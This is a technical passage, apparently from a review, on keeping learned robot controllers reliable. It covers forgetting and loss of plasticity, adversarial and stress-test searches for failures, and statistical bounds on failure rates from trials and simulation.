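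They found the same problem in a simulated four-legged "ant" trained with PPO to run. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. A network that can still learn does worse after each change and then recovers. Standard PPO did well until the first change, but then got worse and worse.

The ant could fail even when the friction stayed the same. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. A robot that made 50 decisions a second and learned from all of them would reach 3 million steps in under 17 hours.

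Loss of plasticity alone does not explain the collapse at constant friction, because the controller also lost a skill it had already learned. A bad update or a shift in its training data may have started the decline. A network that could still learn might have recovered, but this one did not. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes the cause harder to isolate, because a controller that performs badly collects less informative data.

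Inside the failing networks, most units had become dormant, meaning that they hardly ever responded to any input, and the weights had steadily grown. Penalizing large weights helped, but it kept them so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour. The researchers did better by adding a method called continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces a little-used unit with a fresh one. It rates the usefulness u of each unit with a running average:

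u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing weights. The program picks the least useful unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect until training changes those outgoing weights. New units are exempt from replacement for a while. In one image experiment, the program replaced about one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512 units. With this method and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps at constant friction, and it coped with changing friction with little or no loss of plasticity.

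This remedy could make a robot lose emergency skills. The running average mostly reflects the last few hundred inputs, so a unit that responds only when the robot is about to fall would look useless during a long stretch of ordinary walking. Replacing that unit would remove the skill without immediately lowering reward. The ant experiments measured reward under the current friction, so they would not reveal such a loss or show whether the ant could still run at earlier friction levels.

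The method that Gai and colleagues used for leg faults also resets unused weights, which sped up learning on some later faults. It never resets weights assigned to earlier tasks, so it is less likely to erase a rare skill, but it gradually runs out of unused weights for new tasks.

### Anchoring a drone to its simulator

Further training on hardware can cause forgetting even when the task stays the same, because real trials usually begin with the safest manoeuvres. El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023) showed this with a racing drone in *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*. They trained its controller in simulation, then continued training in flight with the drone on a light tether. Most commands were for turns slower than 50° per second, with an occasional one above 100° per second. The controller sometimes failed to follow the larger commands, and small errors then grew rapidly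 into a loss of control.

The reward is part of the explanation, because it favours both following commands and saving power. A hovering drone already follows its commands almost perfectly, so the reward for following them is nearly constant, and the drone can earn more only by using less power. When the data consist entirely of hovering, switching off the motors appears to be the best action.

Anchored learning keeps the critic from simulation and trains another on real flights. It adjusts the controller π to maximize the average of

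Q_real(s, π(s)) · Q_sim(s′, π(s′))^w

where s is a state from real flight, s′ is a state saved from simulation, and w sets how much the simulation counts. The program scales both values to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying them makes it costly to neglect either one. With w = 1, a controller that scores 0.95 in reality and 0.3 in simulation gets 0.285, while one that scores 0.6 in both gets 0.36. Averaging the two scores would favour the first controller.

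El Mabsout and colleagues advise against training a single critic on a simple mix of real and simulated data. The same action in the same state can lead to different results in simulation and in reality, and the critic cannot distinguish real samples from simulated ones.

In free flight, 15 rounds of anchored updates reduced the drone's average current from 13.7 to 7.2 amperes and made its motor commands smoother. Its average tracking error rose from 12.6 to 14.1, a small change compared with the variation between measurements. The method therefore preserved control and saved power, but it did not make the drone follow commands more accurately, although that was one of the goals.

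An anchor can also keep the controller from adapting. In a simpler test, a controller first learned to make a pendulum lean left and then trained to make it lean right. With ordinary further training, the pendulum leaned right, but with the anchor it stood upright, which met neither goal. When simulation and reality require opposite actions in the same state, even the best compromise may fail in both.

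### Adding one uncertainty at a time

Engineers can reduce what a network has to remember by letting a conventional controller do most of the work. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems*, did this for vibration in a simulated car powertrain, the parts that carry power to the wheels. The command is a sum,

u = u_model + u_learned

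in which u_model comes from a controller that engineers derived from a simplified model, and u_learned is a limited correction from a network trained with DDPG.

Training began with the simplified model and then added sources of uncertainty in stages. It varied the masses, then the damping, then introduced a fixed amount of play between moving parts, and finally varied the amount of play. EWC protected the network's weights from one stage to the next. The researchers compared the results on 100 simulated powertrains with random properties:

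| Controller | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based only | 0.715 | 0.738 |
| Model-based with correction, all uncertainties at once | 0.736 | 0.304 |
| Learned only, uncertainties in stages | 0.809 | 0.305 |
| Model-based with correction, uncertainties in stages | 0.640 | 0.220 |

The model-based controller had a reasonable average error but sometimes did very badly. Adding a learned correction made the results much more consistent, and training the correction in stages also lowered the average error. The model-based controller alone did best on a powertrain that matched the simplified model exactly.

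EWC may have contributed little to this result. Each new stage included the earlier powertrains in training, which by itself protects against forgetting, and the researchers did not test the method without EWC. The experiment supports gradual training on top of a conventional controller, though only for one simulated machine.

### When to freeze and retrain

Dohare and colleagues say the usual way to add substantial new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on all the data. This avoids both forgetting and the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn. They compared it with continuing to train the same network on a growing set of image classes, with the old classes kept in the data. Continued training was better at first, but it fell behind after about 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at 100. A few rounds of further training on all the data can therefore be worthwhile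 before training a new network.

For robots, the equivalent is to add the new terrain or load to the simulator and train on the whole collection. Each retraining takes more steps than the last. If the four parking tasks had arrived one by one, retraining on the full set after each arrival would have taken 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for learning them in sequence. That is often practical in simulation, and the extra steps would be worthwhile given how much PPO forgot when trained in sequence.

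Freezing the controller and retraining it offline is the better choice when engineers can reproduce the old and new conditions, the robot can wait for an update, and a failure would be expensive. Engineers can also test the new version on every earlier task before installing it. The training data has to include rare dangers as well as ordinary operation, or the controller may forget how to avoid crashes, which can happen even when it trains on a single task.

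Learning during use makes more sense when conditions change faster than engineers can retrain the controller, or when they cannot reproduce the change. A worn joint on one robot may be such a case. The experiments with the drone and the powertrain suggest ways to limit the damage, by continuing to train on simulated manoeuvres or by restricting the network to a small correction. Engineers can also keep the last tested version on board so the robot can return to it if an update goes wrong.

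## Searching for the conditions that make a controller fail

Testing a new version of a controller before installing it helps only if the tests include conditions in which it fails. The usual test starts the robot in randomly chosen states and easily misses rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues showed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with simulated humanoids that had to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical controller fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 1,000 episodes would miss such a failure 99% of the time, and even a test as long as the training would miss it about 7% of the time.

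Random tests also give little help in choosing which copy of a controller to freeze. When Uesato and colleagues randomly tested 50 copies saved during training, 36 never fell, so the tests could not rank those 36. A search aimed at likely failures identified a copy more than three times as reliable as the one identified by random tests.

### Choosing the disturbances

In such a search, a second program chooses the disturbances instead of leaving them to chance. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on collision-avoidance software for aircraft, looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write the problem as

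maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being in E

where s is the state of the simulation, a is a disturbance, P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures. For the cart-pole task, a is an extra force on the cart at each step.

The searching program learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favors plausible disturbances that make the controller fail. Each disturbance adds its log-probability to the reward, so less plausible pushes lower the reward more. Reaching a failure ends the episode with no further penalty. If time runs out first, the program receives a penalty of 10,000 plus up to 1,000 more, depending on how far the cart and pole still are from failing. This variable penalty helps guide the search before the program has found any failure.

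Because log-probabilities add up, the search can compare one hard push with several soft ones. Suppose the natural pushes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a push of size δ is then −δ²/2σ². This gives −8 for a single push of 4σ and a total of −2 for four pushes of 1σ. If either would topple the pole, the search scores the four small pushes higher, because they are about 400 (e⁶) times as likely.

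Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure can be more probable than the most probable one. Its probability is therefore an upper limit for each failure, but not for all of them combined. A million sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion, would add up to a failure rate of one in 1,000. The search may also settle on a sequence that is more probable than similar ones but not the most probable overall, and the probabilities it calculates are only as accurate as the model of the disturbances.

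*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used the method to find likely near misses between simulated aircraft. A differential version searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached likelier failures than tree search, an older technique, with less computation.

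A search for the most probable crash does not always find one that is useful to an engineer. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. When the researchers built knowledge of driving into the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

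### Learning from earlier, weaker controllers

Some tests record only whether the robot fell, not how close it came to falling, so a search has almost no information to guide it until it finds the first failure. Uesato and colleagues addressed this by using the training log, since earlier versions of a controller fail much more often. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting state and the stage of training. To test the final controller, their program draws many random starting states, runs the robot only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with new draws until the robot fails.

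On the humanoid, the search typically needed 33 episodes to find a fall, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. On a simulated racing car, it needed 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The predictor learned from weaker controllers, so it can greatly overestimate the risk. It can still work well, because the search only needs it to rank the starts correctly.

A simpler approach is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. This found no failures in one humanoid controller because it had learned to handle all of those conditions, though it still fell in others.

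Forgetting can mislead predictors of this kind, because the log makes a situation look safe if earlier versions of the controller coped with it, even when the final version does not. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran logged episodes with the final controller. For a simulated self-driving car trained with SAC, 518 of 5,162 outcomes changed, 291 of them from success to failure. For a humanoid, 845 of 10,658 changed, 406 of them from success to failure. Some of these new failures may be lost skills. Others may be due to chance, since a controller explores at random during training and a borderline episode can go either way. Rerunning the same episodes several times with saved copies of the controller would help to separate the two.

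Later methods improved both the search and the predictor. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, altered the test conditions step by step towards higher predicted risk, and found 50% more failures than by picking from random draws. Xu and colleagues replaced the predictor with a world model that imagines the whole episode, including the controller's actions. Each method could run 50 tests, and only failures missing from the training log counted:

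| Task | World model | Best rival predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 |

These are averages over ten runs, and the difference on the humanoid could be due to chance. Random tests of the parking car found 0.5 failures on average.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for failures in robot arms that pick up and place objects by varying eight conditions, including friction, the object's mass and size, and the number of obstacles. It concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure and records whether the arm missed the object, dropped it, hit something or ran out of time.

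### Toppling a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the search from simulation to hardware. They attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple network that walks without seeing the ground. The other had a memory and a map of the terrain. It had helped a team win an underground robotics contest and rarely failed in the field.

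For each controller they trained an adversary, a network that observes the robot and chooses a disturbance at every step. They kept the disturbances plausible by setting hard limits, without assigning probabilities:

| Disturbance | Simple controller | Field-proven controller |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes | Up to 100 N forwards or sideways, on the body | Up to 15 N, on the feet |
| Commands | Fixed at 0.4 m/s forwards | Up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s |
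| Error in sensed orientation | None | Up to 3° of roll and pitch |

Against the field-proven controller, a disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. While the robot stayed up, the adversary earned at each step

−1 + 0.1·g + 0.05·(ω_x² + ω_y²) + 5·τ

where g runs from −1 when the robot is upright to 1 when it is on its back, the ω terms measure how fast the body is rocking, and τ is the amount by which the joints exceed their torque limits. The −1 rewards a quick fall, and the other terms show the adversary that it is getting closer. Shi and colleagues also penalized abrupt changes in the adversary's output, because without that penalty it switched between extremes in a way that real sensor errors do not.

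Shi and colleagues tried a more obvious reward for the adversary, the negative of the controller's own, as in RARL, but the robot did not fall. Much of a walking controller's reward is for following speed commands, so an adversary can score well by making the robot walk badly without making it fall.

Four standard tests of the simple controller served as a comparison for the adversary: a constant push, pushes that changed every two seconds, the same changing pushes at full strength, and a short blow. The direction was random each time. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time with the same maximum force. Unlike the standard tests, it could time each push to the robot's movements.

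The researchers also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller, using a joystick to push the simulated robot and override its sideways and turning commands. Only three made it fall, after an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds per attack, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary restricted to five changes per second. Each volunteer had only five minutes, so the result is weak evidence of what an experienced tester could find in a week.

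The field-proven controller withstood every attack that used only pushes, only commands or only orientation errors, but any two of these together could make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues tested the real robot with false orientation readings and commands, which they could feed in through software. It fell on flat ground when the orientation error could reach 3°, but not when they scaled it down to 2°. Both results matched the simulation.

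An error of 3° is realistic in size. When the researchers compared the robot's own estimate with a motion-capture system on a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3°, and it tends to grow on rough or slippery ground. But ordinary errors do not follow the pattern the adversary learned, which coordinates the error with harmful commands.

Controllers that are not learned can also have such weaknesses. In simulation, the same kind of attack toppled another four-legged robot, whose controller plans its steps from a hand-built model of the physics.

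### Retraining on the failures

Shi and colleagues then retrained the field-proven controller in simulation, where the robot faced the learned adversary in 5% of cases and the usual random disturbances in the rest. New adversaries trained against the retrained controller could not make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator gave it extra pushes. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller had quickly lost it.

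After retraining, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on four kinds of terrain. This is good evidence that the controller did not generally get worse at ordinary walking, but it could still have lost a rare emergency response. Keeping 95% of the earlier kind of training probably helped. Shi and colleagues warn that too many adversarial trials make a controller overcautious.

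One round of retraining may repair only one weakness. Another experiment started with a simple controller trained without sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes but still fell when a second adversary pushed it to the right. A second round of retraining made it much more resistant to pushes in both directions.

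In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) addressed excessive caution by penalizing the adversary for every step on which it interfered. The adversary learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and attack as the robot approached stairs. Constant attacks made the controller so cautious that, without disturbances, it did worse than one trained with domain randomization alone. When the penalty was too high, the adversary attacked too rarely to teach the controller much.

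In tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 trials on each of five terrains, the controller trained with domain randomization succeeded in 64 of 100 trials, and the one trained against the selective adversary succeeded in 90. On stairs, success rose from 45% to 85%. The terrain was ordinary and no adversary was present, so the adversary's learned attacks had exposed weaknesses that matter in normal use.

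Once found, a failure can also supply training data directly. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) makes altered copies of a failure state in the simulator and runs a recovery program from each, so one failure yields many examples of how to recover. Some copies start before the failure, while the robot can still avoid it. Ferguson and Law's restarts from the beginning of an episode did not ensure this. Training also keeps the data from all earlier rounds, which helps keep the controller from forgetting earlier repairs.

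### What a search cannot settle

A search can show that a failure is possible without showing how often it happens. Suppose a robot falls only after seven pushes in a row, each within a specific tenth of its possible range. An adversary can learn this sequence and make the robot fall every time, while random pushes would produce it on average once in ten million attempts. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but their experiments do not measure it.

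Adaptive stress testing partly accounts for how likely a failure is by preferring probable disturbances. Uesato and colleagues corrected for how heavily their search favoured risky starts, which let them estimate the failure rate. The rate may matter less to an engineer who wants to repair the controller, since even an improbable sequence can point to a common weakness, as the humanoid trials suggest.

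A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a controller is safe. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, an adversary with an unsuitable reward failed against a controller that another adversary could topple. Each adversary tended to settle on one form of attack. By changing the reward, the researchers found others, including attacks that made the robot's body hit its own leg or overloaded a knee motor. Surviving repeated searches with different rewards and random seeds is stronger evidence of safety, but the researchers acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

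A search in simulation may also exploit the simulator's errors and find falls that would never happen to a real robot. The only reliable check is to replay the failures on hardware, which is practical because a search produces only a few cases. The match at 2° and 3° is encouraging, but it comes from one robot on flat ground, and Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the simulated forces on the real robot. Replays also cannot reveal failures that the simulator leaves out.

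### Testing controllers that go on learning

When a controller keeps learning during use, engineers also need to know which changes it can learn to handle and whether it keeps its old abilities. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) introduces AlphaTest, a tool for checking both. It changes the physics of a task, lets a trained controller continue learning for up to half its original training time, and then tests it on the new and old tasks.

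A controller solves the cart-pole task if it averages 475 steps. It has adapted to a changed task if it averages at least 380 steps there, 20% below that score. It has kept its old ability if it still averages at least 450 in the original task, 5% below. AlphaTest repeats the learning three times for each change and uses the majority result.

Every test requires a new round of learning, so the tool has to choose its tests carefully. It first makes the task harder in large steps until the controller fails to adapt. It then repeatedly halves the distance between a success and a failure until the two are close together. Many such pairs trace the frontier of what the controller can learn.

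Biagiola and Tonella applied this to cart-pole controllers, varying the length of the pole from 0.5 to 4 and the friction of the track from 0 to 51.2:

| Method | Share of changes it adapted to | Share of those in which it kept its old ability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 95% |
| DQN | 27% | 76% |
| SAC | 12% | 86% |

The first column depends on the range of changes, so it is useful mainly for comparing the methods. All three adapted to the highest friction, but none adapted to the longest pole.

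PPO forgot least here, although it forgot fastest in the parking experiment. The conditions here favored it, since learning stopped as soon as the controller had adapted, and the researchers had reduced PPO's clipping limit ε to 0.08 because it could not keep its earlier performance with the usual values. When the task was driving an underpowered car up a hill, PPO again adapted to the most changes but kept its old ability in only 55% of them, compared with about 80% for the other two algorithms.

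With more learning time, controllers adapted to more new conditions but more often lost their old ability. Biagiola and Tonella doubled the learning time for one method on each of four tasks. The range of changes the controllers adapted to grew by 35% on average, while the share in which they kept their old ability fell by 10%.

Forgetting did not increase steadily with the size of the change. DQN lost its original skill after adapting to some moderately long poles on low-friction tracks, but kept it after many other changes. Testing only the largest expected change could therefore miss smaller changes that cause forgetting.

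AlphaTest's pass criterion is also based on average reward, so a controller can pass even if it drops the pole almost immediately in one episode out of 20. Engineers could look for such failures by applying Lee's differential search to the copies of a controller saved before and after adaptation, and searching for disturbances that make only the newer copy fail.

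## How many trials show that a controller is safe enough

Searching for failures can show that a controller fails, but an upper limit on how often it fails must come from trials sampled at random from the conditions of use. Establishing a low limit takes a great many trials.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a controller has an unknown failure probability p and succeeds in all of n independent trials. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

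(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is very close to 3/n if n is more than a few dozen, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After a thousand clean trials, the limit is therefore 0.3%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. At 20 seconds each, that is about a week of continuous running, not counting the time to reset the robot.

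The 95% describes the method. If a controller's true failure rate were above the limit, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing every trial without a failure. The probability that this particular controller is safe also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test, so it may not be 95%.

When some trials fail, engineers can use the exact binomial limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With k failures, the limit is the p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%:

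Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick which j trials fail. The table gives the resulting 95% upper limits.

| Trials | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 6.16% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

An interval with both a lower and an upper limit usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If a controller fails in two of 20 trials, the interval for its failure rate runs from 1.2% to 31.7%.

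Most published robot tests belong in the top row. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) says that studies typically report success rates based on 20 to 40 real trials. The walking robot that Dai and colleagues retrained succeeded in all five of its trials on an oiled sheet, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of 45%.

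A safe controller can also fail the test. If a controller fails on average once in 30,000 episodes, its failure rate is a third of a 1 in 10,000 limit, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

### Average scores

Some tests produce a score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of 500 steps for which the pole stays up. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any such score. The chance that the measured average exceeds the true average by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

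ε = √( ln 20 / 2n )

A margin of 0.05 takes about 600 trials, and half that margin takes four times as many.

The inequality ignores how much the scores vary, so it requires more trials than necessary when failures are rare. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it gives a limit of 3.9%, while the binomial formula gives 0.3%. With the inequality, a margin of 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million trials. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the measured variance and are much tighter when most trials have the same outcome. A bound on the average score does not establish the failure rate, because a controller that always drops the pole at step 495 still scores 0.99.

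### Testing the dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by making dangerous conditions more common in the test than in use, and then correcting for it. If a condition has probability P in use and q in the test, a failure under that condition counts as

w = P/q

failures instead of one.

Say a strong gust hits the cart in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. The controller drops the pole in 10% of those episodes and never otherwise, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An engineer who knows how common gusts are, but not how the controller copes with them, runs 2,000 episodes. Half always include a gust, and half follow the conditions of use. Gusts are then about 500 times as common as in use, so each failure in a gust counts as 1/500. With the expected 100 failures, the estimate is

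100 × (1/500) / 2,000 = 0.0001

with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary trials would need about a million episodes for the same precision.

An upper limit is harder to get than an estimate. The binomial formula does not apply to failures with different weights, so Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They take a fraction α of the trials from the risky conditions and the rest from the conditions of use. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

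Z + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where Z is the average of the weighted failures over N trials and V is their variance. For the gusts, α is one half and W is 2. At 95% confidence the three terms are 0.0001, 0.00003 and 0.0086, so the upper limit is about 0.87%, or 87 times the estimate.

Much of this gap is unavoidable. The engineer saw about 1,000 episodes in calm weather without a failure, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.3% in those conditions. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed to measure a danger the engineer already suspects, but it does little to reveal unsuspected ones. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) similarly warns that the method can fail when the test conditions do not cover the important region well.

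The limit improves quickly as trials accumulate. When Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that has to brake behind another, the gap between the limit and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials. The gap for the binomial limit shrank in proportion to 1/√N.

Uneven weights also reduce what each trial is worth. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used weighted trials to evaluate a simulated four-legged robot that failed only about once in 2,800 episodes. They also used them on a real arm that picks up a banana. The 50 real trials had an effective sample size of 12.44. The usual formula for this is

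(Σw)² / Σw²

which equals the number of trials when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single trial dominates. The problem grows when the test changes the disturbance at every time step, because the weights multiply. If each of 100 pushes is 10% more likely in the test than in use, the whole episode has a weight of 1/1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00007.

### New environments from the same source

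These limits require new trials after training, but *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) derives a limit from the training environments. Training fits the controller to those environments, so its performance there overstates how well it would do in new ones. The method corrects for this by adding a penalty based on how closely training could have fitted the controller to the training environments.

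The designer first spreads probability over many possible controllers, before looking at any environment. This starting distribution is P₀. Training on N sampled environments then shifts the probability towards controllers that do well, which gives a new distribution P. In use, the robot draws its controller from P. If every episode has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, then with probability at least 1 − δ

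C_new(P) ≤ C_train(P) + √( ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / 2N )

The expected cost in new environments is at most the average cost in the training environments plus a penalty. The penalty shrinks with more training environments and grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀), which measures how far training has moved the probabilities.

Suppose P₀ is spread evenly over 50 controllers and training selects one of them. The divergence is then ln 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.08. Choosing among a million controllers would raise the penalty only to 0.11, because the logarithm grows slowly.

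Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that steers among 20 to 40 cylinders, with 50 possible controllers. Using a tighter form of the same inequality and 100 training environments, they calculated with 99% confidence that the collision rate was at most 17.8%. This upper bound fell to 12.1% with 1,000 environments and 9.6% with 10,000. The true rate, which they measured in 100,000 further environments, was between 8% and 9% each time.

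They then trained a controller for a 75-gram drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 five-second flights through obstacles in a netted area. It carried no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system computed what such a sensor would have measured. The result agrees with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it, because so few flights show only that the success rate is above about 72%. The guarantee covers the simulated drone, and whether it holds for the real one depends on how accurate the simulator is.

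The method also works for neural networks, although the limits are looser. A simulated arm trained to grasp 2,000 objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new objects, and it grasped 82.0% of the 1,000 it was tested on. The same network trained without the penalty grasped about 78%, so the penalty seems to have improved the controller as well as the guarantee.

### A guarantee for most tasks

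An average over environments can hide poor performance in one of them, as with the controller that did badly with one pole length out of ten. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) therefore judge each task separately in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. The user chooses a threshold B, such as a success rate of 90%. The method then gives a lower limit on the share of new tasks in which the controller's expected performance reaches B. A new task may be a new floor or load as well as a new goal.

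Engineers can test only some of the possible tasks and only a limited number of episodes in each, so there are two layers of sampling. For each sampled task, the calculation first uses the episodes to compute a lower limit on performance that holds with probability 1 − β. If the outcome is success or failure, it uses Clopper and Pearson's method. It then counts the tasks whose lower limit is below B. If all the lower limits were certain to be right, this count could be used directly in the binomial formula, with tasks in place of trials. Since a few may be wrong, the theorem allows for some number of errors, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker.

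In their navigation example, a robot must take five steps along a track and slips off with probability p at each step. Its success rate is (1 − p)⁵, and p differs between tasks. With p = 0.02 the success rate is 90.4%, just above a 90% threshold. But 1,000 episodes would typically give a lower limit of only about 87% at β = 0.0001, so this task would count as falling short. Borderline tasks like this make the guarantee more pessimistic than the truth. With 250 sampled tasks, 1,000 episodes in each and 99% confidence, the guaranteed share was still close to the true share. Schnitzer and colleagues could calculate the true share because they had chosen the distribution of p.

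The extra layer weakens the guarantee. If the lower limits of all 250 tasks reached B, the theorem with β = 0.0001 would guarantee that about 94% of new tasks reach B too, compared with 98% if the performance in every sampled task were known exactly.

The guarantees also held for simulated running and walking robots of varying mass and size when Schnitzer and colleagues checked them against results from ten million episodes per environment.

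### Growing a region of safe operation

Engineers can also ask from which starting states a controller is safe. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, start with a small region of starting states where they can prove, using a simplified linear model, that a simple controller is safe. They train a neural network on scenarios from this region by changing its weights at random and moving towards the changes that improve its performance. Then they test it on new random scenarios. If it fails in any, they add those to the training set, retrain the network and restart the test from zero.

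Once the network passes, the program enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the process. If it cannot find a network that passes, it goes back to the last one that did and stops enlarging the region along that axis. The result is a network and a region in which, with 99% confidence, the network breaks a safety limit or falls below a stated return in at most 1% of random scenarios. By the formula for clean trials, this level of confidence requires 459 scenarios without a failure.

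The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically proved ones for the cart-pole task and 224 times as large for a four-rotor drone. If these factors refer to volume, which the method maximizes, they differ mostly because the cart-pole state has four dimensions and the drone's has 12. In both cases, the region's axes would be about 57% longer on average.

Four versions of SAC, all trained with domain randomization, failed the same check. They broke a safety limit in 7% to 20% of scenarios in the enlarged cart-pole region, even though their training returns had levelled off. They had trained mainly for average return, while the new method concentrates on the worst scenarios it has found.

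On the real cart-pole system, a version trained with sensor and motor noise settled within 58 to 85 steps, while the version trained without noise took 699 to 941. On the real drone, it had the lowest average tracking error, including when a powerful fan blew at the drone, while the mathematically proved controller failed with the fan on. These results come from a few runs of each task, so they show better control but do not measure a failure rate.

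Two drone controllers saved after the first stage had passed the statistical check for the small region, but neither completed a course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region predicts better transfer to reality. The failure also shows that the check applies only to the simulator and scenarios it sampled. The more detailed simulator had different physics, and the course was a different task.

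### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap but biased. Badithela and colleagues correct the bias with a small number of environments in which the robot runs both in simulation and in reality. Their estimate of the average real score is

(average simulated score in all environments) + (average of real minus simulated score in the paired environments)

If the simulated average is 0.80 and the real robot scores 0.10 lower than the simulation in the paired environments, the estimate for the real robot is 0.70. More simulation makes the 0.80 more precise, but only real trials improve the 0.10 correction.

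The method therefore helps only when the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both vary equally, their correlation has to exceed 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired objects. For one controller, with a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For another controller, a large pretrained network, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth. When the researchers left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation did not help.

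The theorem assumes that the paired and additional environments come from the same source. In the experiment, the 60 paired environments came from about 120 physical objects, while the additional ones came from an online library that the researchers filtered for similar items. An interval of width 0.16 is also far too wide for estimating failure rates of about 1 in 1,000.

*X4Val* (2026) does not need pairs. It trains a network on a few real results and a lot of data from other sources, such as simulators or earlier controllers, then uses the network's predictions to reduce uncertainty about the real average. Methods of this kind, known as control variates, can be overconfident in small samples. When Badithela and colleagues tested one such method, its intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

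### Stopping early

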